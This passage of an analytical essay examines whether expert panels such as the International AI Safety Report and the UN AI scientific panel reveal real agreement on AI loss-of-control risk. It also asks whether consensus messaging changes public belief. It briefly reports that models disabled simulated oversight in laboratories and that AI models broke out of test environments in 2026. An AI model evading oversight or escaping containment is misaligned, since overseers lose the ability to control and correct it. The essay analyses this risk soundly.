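The 2026 wording no longer has a separate group for experts who think loss of control is likely. Someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% could now both belong to the group who think it merits attention. The wording also has no time limit, so an expert who considers loss of control implausible before 2030 but likely by 2060 could switch groups without changing their mind. The change in wording therefore doesn't show that experts became less worried or moved closer together.

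The key findings on loss of control in both editions also leave out how many experts hold each view, so "some" could mean three people or half the field. The surveys of AI researchers give at least a rough idea of the numbers, despite their low response rates.

The 2025 edition is more helpful where it makes a conditional claim. Bengio and the other contributors write that if AI progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out that AI will become capable of escaping human control within several years, but that this is unlikely if progress is slower. Two experts who disagree about the pace of progress could both accept this claim, and we will learn which condition holds as AI develops.

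### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly established its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to Minkara, its 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029 and come from academia, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations. The assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and European countries voted in favor.

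The panel's task is to document scientific evidence, consensus and disagreement without recommending policies. Members serve in a personal capacity, and governments don't approve what they write. They released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, less than five months after their term began. The United Nations (2026) expects their first comprehensive report in 2027. On the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, the panel also promises shorter briefs on fast-moving issues.

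The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) takes a firmer position on loss of control than either edition of the International AI Safety Report. It states that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, that current oversight can't adequately manage this risk, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. In the press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio similarly said that science can't currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" as it becomes more capable.

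As with the open letters, people with very different estimates of the risk can agree that no one can guarantee a system is safe. Such statements help a regulator who wants to know whether anyone can certify a system as safe, but they don't show how worried the panel is.

The members describe the report as their "broad consensus" and don't expect each of them to endorse every point. They affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". Suppose that 22 of the 40 think loss of control is at least 10% likely this century, 12 think it is less likely, and 6 think nobody can estimate it. All 40 could still broadly support the report. An anonymous vote on each main claim would reveal such a split and take almost no effort.

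### Agreement on narrower questions

Other groups have avoided the question of how likely catastrophe is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is an agreement on what researchers should study. Its contributors acknowledge that experts do not agree on the likelihood of loss of control, and give this as a reason to develop better ways of assessing the risk. They cite the International AI Safety Report for this claim, so the paper isn't separate evidence that experts do not agree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) again has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk.

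People with very different fears can agree on research priorities because the same experiment may interest all of them. For example, a skeptic and a pessimist may both want someone to run a test for deception, even though only the pessimist expects it to find something worrying. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament likewise agreed more about priorities than about the danger.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross. An AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about its ability to do any of these things.

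Experts can draw such lines without agreeing on a probability, and the agreement is notable given the rivalry between the two countries. But the participants chose one another and had no authority over AI companies. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke out of test environments, which came uncomfortably close to what the line on cyberattacks was meant to prevent.

### Does the comparison with climate hold?

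Climate scientists have more than a century of temperature measurements and can check whether their models reproduce past changes. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the evidence consists of theory, forecasts, and experiments on weaker systems that may not behave like stronger ones. If a panel on AI applied the IPCC's rules strictly, it would have to assign low confidence to most claims about superintelligence, because the evidence is thin and experts disagree.

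Readers may mistake low confidence for low probability, a problem the IPCC has also faced. In 2021 it gave a likely range for sea-level rise but added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two meters by 2100 couldn't be ruled out if emissions were very high, because scientists don't fully understand how ice sheets collapse. A panel on AI could describe extinction similarly, without inventing a probability.

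AI also changes much faster than the climate. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, tasks become between three and eight times as long in a year:

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8

If recent trends continued, the tasks AI systems can complete would become more than a thousand times as long over a six-year IPCC cycle. Even an annual report can go out of date almost immediately. Writing on the first International AI Safety Report ended on December 5, 2024. Before the report came out the next month, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had thought was out of reach. Bengio added a note telling readers to bear this in mind.

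He and his lead writers then began publishing shorter updates between editions. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) introduced the first in October 2025, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) followed with a second in November. An Oxford proposal for the UN panel, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), recommended half-yearly reports and extra ones on urgent topics. Frequent updates help keep a panel's findings current but leave less time for outside review.

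The third difference is that AI companies hold much of the evidence, whereas oil companies never controlled the temperature measurements used in climate science. The UN panel notes that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, so confidence in safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed the 2026 International AI Safety Report and could have corrected mistakes about their own systems, but the report's writers could not make the companies disclose anything.

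The usual reply to all three problems is that a panel can be useful without settling a question. It can set out what experts know, what they dispute, and what evidence would resolve the disputes. Bengio and colleagues come close to this by tracing the disagreement about loss of control to three factors. The findings and disputes in the table below are theirs, and the last column lists evidence that might settle each dispute.

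| Factor | Known by late 2025 | Disputed | What could help decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI agents fail at long tasks and can't reliably copy themselves to new computers | Whether they will become able to escape control | Regular tests of long tasks and self-copying |
| Tendency | Models have disabled simulated oversight in laboratories | Whether they would do this in ordinary use, and more often as they improve | Incident reports, and tests that models can't recognize |
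| Opportunity | Access to computing and critical systems makes escape easier and more harmful | How much access people will give AI | Company records of what their AI systems are allowed to do |

This makes a vague disagreement much easier to investigate. The break-outs of summer 2026, for example, provided new evidence about tendency after the 2026 edition came out. But such evidence may not produce agreement, since even the best questions in the 2023 adversarial collaboration would have narrowed the gap only slightly. Bengio and colleagues also concede that it is hard to say how capable a model must be before governments should require safeguards.

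### Do panels hide minority views?

When authors can't agree on something, they may leave it out. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century. That range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets, because the authors didn't think the science allowed them to estimate it. The IPCC stated this openly, but anyone who saw only the numbers could have taken 59 centimeters for the worst case. A similar omission in a report on superintelligence would be a serious flaw, since people most want to know about the worst case.

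The International AI Safety Report has mostly avoided overstating agreement among experts. When an interim version appeared in 2024, Computer Weekly led its story with the experts' lack of agreement. Both full editions mention people who find loss of control implausible as well as those who take extinction seriously. The report may even overstate disagreement, since "some" and "others" can make a small minority look as large as its opponents.

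The UN panel gives more reason for concern. Its section on AI agents presents the growing risk of loss of control as a finding and doesn't mention that many experts doubt it. Yet the panel's mandate includes recording disagreement, and the report that Bengio chairs had cited several of the doubters five months earlier. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) concluded that the evidence makes loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, though plausible enough to justify continued monitoring. The two conclusions are compatible, because a risk can grow quickly from a very low level. But a government deciding how much to spend on the problem would want to know both, and the panel could include them in the comprehensive report due in 2027.

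### Have governments or one school of thought taken over?

Governments have clearly influenced the IPCC's summaries. Their influence on the AI reports is less evident, because they can't veto the text. Britain funds and staffs the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, which could give it some influence, but the writers say they had full discretion over the content.

The bigger problem so far is that a government can decline to take part. An official from the US Commerce Department sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition names the same countries except the United States, which also voted against the UN panel. Two American scientists serve on the UN panel in a personal capacity, but that doesn't commit the US government to anything. According to the panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers,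 so a consensus is much less useful if the US government hasn't signed it and can ignore it.

The suspicion that one school of thought dominates these panels comes mostly from who runs them. Bengio leads or co-leads both, and has signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the call to prohibit superintelligence. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, he said that "we can't be in total denial" about risks for which evidence is now appearing. The 2026 edition also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to focus on risks from the most advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues explain that other bodies, including the UN panel, cover those subjects, but critics who think present harms deserve more attention could see the change as favoring the other side.

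However, the contributors included critics of alarm about AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, worked on both editions, Narayanan as an adviser and Kapoor as a writer. So did Thomas Dietterich, who had objected to the "AI-doomer" slant of the AI Impacts survey. Advisers can't force changes, so being listed doesn't prove that they were satisfied with the result. But the panel found that the systems of the time couldn't escape human control, which would be an unlikely conclusion for a group of alarmists.

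The overlap in membership between the bodies is a better-founded worry. At least five of the UN panel's 40 members, including Bengio, had also worked on the International AI Safety Report. Bengio also helped write the Singapore Consensus and takes part in the International Dialogues. Similar conclusions from all four groups therefore partly reflect the views of the same people.

The UN panel's leadership would matter most if governments adopted the proposed ban and asked the panel whether the condition for lifting it, broad scientific consensus, had been met. One of the panel's current leaders signed the call for the ban and would help judge whether to lift it. Replacing him with a scientist from an AI company would create the opposite conflict of interest, so governments would need co-chairs from both sides or a chair who had not taken a public position.

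## Does telling the public what experts think change what the public believes?

Even if a scientific panel showed that experts agreed about superintelligence, public opinion would change only if people heard about the agreement and took it as a reason to change their minds. Most research on whether people respond this way is about climate change, where nearly all experts agree but many people don't realize it.

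### From a message to a policy preference

The gateway belief model is the hypothesis that when people learn that experts agree, they first raise their estimate of how many experts agree (perceived consensus). They then become more inclined to believe the claim and worry about it, which makes them more willing to support action. Perceived consensus is the "gateway" because, in this model, the message affects belief, worry and support for action only by changing perceived consensus.

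van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested this on 1,104 Americans. Most of them saw some version of the message that 97% of climate scientists think humans are causing climate change, and a control group did not. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points more than in the control group.

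The researchers then measured how closely each change went with the next. Each extra point of perceived consensus went with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening and 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it, on scales from 0 to 100:

12.8 × 0.12 ≈ 1.5 points

12.8 × 0.15 ≈ 1.9 points

Multiplying through every route in the model gives a rise of about 1.3 points in worry and only 0.5 points in support for public action.

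Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, repeated the test with 10,527 people on six continents. They also summarize two meta-analyses, which combine many earlier, mostly American studies. The last two columns below give standardized effects, meaning the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of answers.

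| Step | US experiment (points out of 100) | Meta-analyses | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 12.8 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 1.5 | 0.09 to 0.12 for beliefs and worry | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 1.9 | (as above) | 0.10 |
| Worry | 1.3 | (as above) | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.5 | No effect, in the one that reported it | 0.02 |

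An effect of 0.47 means that the average person who saw the message gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the control group. With an effect of 0.05, that figure is 52%, where 50% would mean no effect. Consensus messages are therefore good at correcting people's views of what scientists believe, but much less effective at changing people's own beliefs.

### Does the effect reach policy, and does it last?

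van der Linden and colleagues called their results the strongest evidence to date that public understanding of the consensus matters. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, a reanalysis of the same data, objects that people who saw the message did not end up with significantly different beliefs about climate change, or significantly more support for action, than the control group.

The experiment also can't establish the later steps of the model, because it randomly assigned the message but not worry. We can be confident that the message raised perceived consensus. But if people who became more worried also became more supportive, the worry may have caused the support, or something else may have caused both.

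The two sides' numbers are closer than their disagreement would suggest. If the standard deviation of people's support for action is about 20 points, a half-point rise is a standardized effect of 0.025, almost exactly what the 27-country test found. An effect that small is very hard to distinguish from zero, even with thousands of participants. Većkalov and colleagues conclude that a single message does not seem to be enough to change people's preferences on major policies.

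Another objection is that people who have just read "97%" may simply repeat it. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* checks this with data from 7,000 of the participants in the 27-country test and 6,301 Americans in a 2019 replication of the original experiment. The message still reduced misperceptions when the researchers assumed that every answer at or near 97% came from memory or a wish to please. People who answered exactly 97% also changed their own beliefs slightly more than the others, when they should have changed them less if they were only repeating the number.

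Some studies have detected the effect on perceived consensus days or weeks later. Those follow-ups are too short to show whether a message would still matter at an election a year away. Repeating the message could help where people also hear opposing claims, but the benefit probably shrinks as people become familiar with the message.

Political resistance was less of a problem than critics had expected. The message changed Republicans' estimates more than Democrats' in the 2015 experiment, and it worked slightly better among right-leaning participants in the 27-country test. Both groups started with lower estimates of scientific agreement, so they had more to correct.

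### Baum's advice for superintelligence

In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Seth Baum draws on the climate research and recommends that experts work towards agreement through research articles, conferences and private correspondence before they publicize whatever agreement they reach. He insists that the agreement should rest on the best possible analysis and not be "consensus for the sake of consensus".

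Baum would start with easier points, such as that several groups are trying to build AGI. Harder questions, such as whether a dangerous system could fool its testers, would come later. He thinks agreement will be harder to reach than it was on climate change, where the core science, that greenhouse gases trap heat, is relatively simple. Nobody has an equally simple account of how a superintelligence would behave.

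Companies now announce plans to build superintelligence, so the easy point he chose hardly needs an expert survey to support it. A better choice today might be the UN panel's statement that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. This statement would help a voter decide whether to trust a company's assurances.

Baum also warned that agreement isn't enough, since misinformation about global warming still thrives despite the consensus. He still expected publicity to help, citing studies in which consensus messages increased support for climate policy. The larger 27-country test gives less reason to expect that.

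### What happens when the message is about AI?

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole gateway model on the dangers of superintelligence. A few have tested parts of it or examined a related subject.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) is the closest match in method. It reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific agreement raised perceived consensus, which was associated with more favorable beliefs, more hope, and more support for AI research. The model may therefore apply to AI, but these messages were about AI's benefits, and a message meant to produce worry could work differently.

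The closest match in subject is a 2024 poll by AI Impacts, in which an appeal to expert opinion did worst of eleven arguments at raising people's estimates of the risk. The full version of the argument, in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, is that the median expert often gives "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to extinction or similar disempowerment. But before reading any argument, the median participant already put the chance at 11%, and the average was 24%. One reader of the results suggested that people had moved towards the 5%. If so, they were listening to experts who were less worried than they were. This is only a plausible guess, because the poll had only about 45 people per argument.

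Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested messages about jobs in March 2024. They told randomly chosen groups of Americans that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) reports that, among 2,440 participants, the three messages together raised concern about unemployment but did not change support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, perhaps because it seemed more credible. The study didn't test the gateway model, because its messages didn't mention how many experts agreed, but it found the same gap between concern and support for policy.

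People usually underestimate how much climate scientists agree, so learning the true level of agreement makes them more concerned. On AI, however, the public may already be more worried than the experts. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed AI experts and American voters about 18 risks, and the voters rated them as more likely and more harmful than the experts did. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* shows that experts are also far more likely than the public to expect AI to be good for jobs and the economy.

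The gateway model depends on what people think experts believe, and nobody seems to have measured that for extinction risk. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) measured it for a different question, whether an AI with subjective experience will exist by 2034. The 385 members of the public who guessed the median AI researcher's answer typically said 50%, but the actual median was 25%. If people overestimate researchers' fear of extinction in the same way, telling them accurately what researchers think would make them less worried.

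### Three true messages from one survey

When experts are split, there is more than one honest way to describe what they think. For example, someone could turn the answers to the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment in AI Impacts' 2023 survey into three accurate messages:

| Message | What a reader might reasonably infer | What the reader might get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The median AI researcher puts the chance at 5% | Experts see a small but real risk | That most experts agree on about 5% |
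| 47% of AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more | Nearly half the field is seriously worried | That the other 53% see no risk |
| At least half say 5% or less, 47% say 10% or more, and the average is 16% | Experts disagree widely | That the experts know nothing, so their answers don't matter |

Suppose a reader starts at 11%, like the median participant in AI Impacts' poll, and moves halfway towards the figure they see. Their estimate would fall to 8% after seeing the experts' median and rise to 13.5% after seeing the average. It might not change after seeing the 47% figure, since they already belong to the more worried group. A reader who starts at 1% would probably become more worried after seeing any of the three. So a message can alarm or reassure someone depending on which accurate statistic it uses.

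The third message is the most informative because the 5% median doesn't show the division between researchers who said 5% or less and those who said 10% or more. AI Impacts shows the spread even more fully for a related question, in a chart with one bar for each of 800 respondents. A fair report would also mention that only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and that the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

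A communicator could also report what most researchers agree on, such as giving AI safety research a higher priority. This avoids having to choose a probability, but readers could mistake agreement that AI safety deserves more research for agreement that catastrophe is likely.

### How people respond when experts disagree

Telling people that 70% of experts agree may be much less persuasive than telling them that 97% do. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which even slight perceived dissent among scientists reduced public support for environmental policy. In a possible example from the 27-country test, one group learned that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis and that 97% agree humans are causing it. Adding the 88% figure did not increase belief in a crisis, worry or support for action.

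Participants had already guessed 84% agreement on average, so telling them it was 88% gave them little new information. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% may not have been high enough to convince people, but we can't conclude from this test that it would fail to persuade people who expected 50%.

Landrum and Slater also consider it an open question whether descriptions of expert agreement should give an exact percentage, as they commonly do. They cite studies in which consensus messages made people doubt the source or even move in the opposite direction. Such reactions are far from universal, since in the 27-country test, people with less trust in climate scientists changed their estimates of the consensus more than others did.

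Stating uncertainty seems to reduce trust less than communicators fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people on subjects such as migration and global warming. Adding a numerical range made people see the figure as less certain but barely reduced their trust in it or its source. Vague verbal warnings reduced trust somewhat more. This supports giving a range of estimates for AI too, although a range that reflects disagreement between experts differs from one that reflects measurement error.

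False claims about how far experts agree can also affect people. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* quotes van der Linden as saying that misinformation about the climate consensus undermines support for action, though its effects on particular beliefs are hard to predict. It is false to say that scientists are divided over whether humans are warming the planet. But they are divided over whether superintelligence would kill us, so there the misleading claim would be that they had settled the question either way.

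### Could a campaign for consensus spoil it?

Agreement among experts is good evidence partly because they can reach their conclusions separately. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each researcher has a 60% chance of judging it correctly. If ten researchers judge it independently and all say it is true, the odds that they are right are:

(0.6 / 0.4)^10 ≈ 58 to 1

If nine of the ten experts just follow the first, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, even though the headline is still "ten out of ten experts agree." A campaign that makes dissent embarrassing, or funds only researchers who share its view, could produce such a headline without adding any evidence.

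It could also make the message less persuasive. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), an experiment with 2,545 Americans, found that up to about 40% of the effect of climate consensus information on belief came from changes in how credible people found the scientists. People who suspected that someone had organized the agreement might find the scientists less credible. AI scientists start with less credibility. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans view them more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because people believe AI scientists' work is causing unintended consequences. That belief might make the scientists' warnings easier to accept, but it could also make people doubt their judgment.

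Researchers' agreement can still be informative when they don't work in isolation. If one finds a flaw in an argument and nine others change their minds after checking it, their opinions are no longer independent, but the researchers are better informed. Baum's proposal relies on this kind of exchange, and a campaign can encourage it by funding research, including research by skeptics, without asking for a particular answer.

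Organizers can also protect independence by recording each researcher's estimate privately before any discussion, as the 2022 forecasting tournament did, and again afterwards with the reasons for any change. Agreement that resulted from a new experiment would deserve more weight than agreement that resulted from a famous colleague speaking first. It would also help if the people collecting the estimates were not campaigning for a result.
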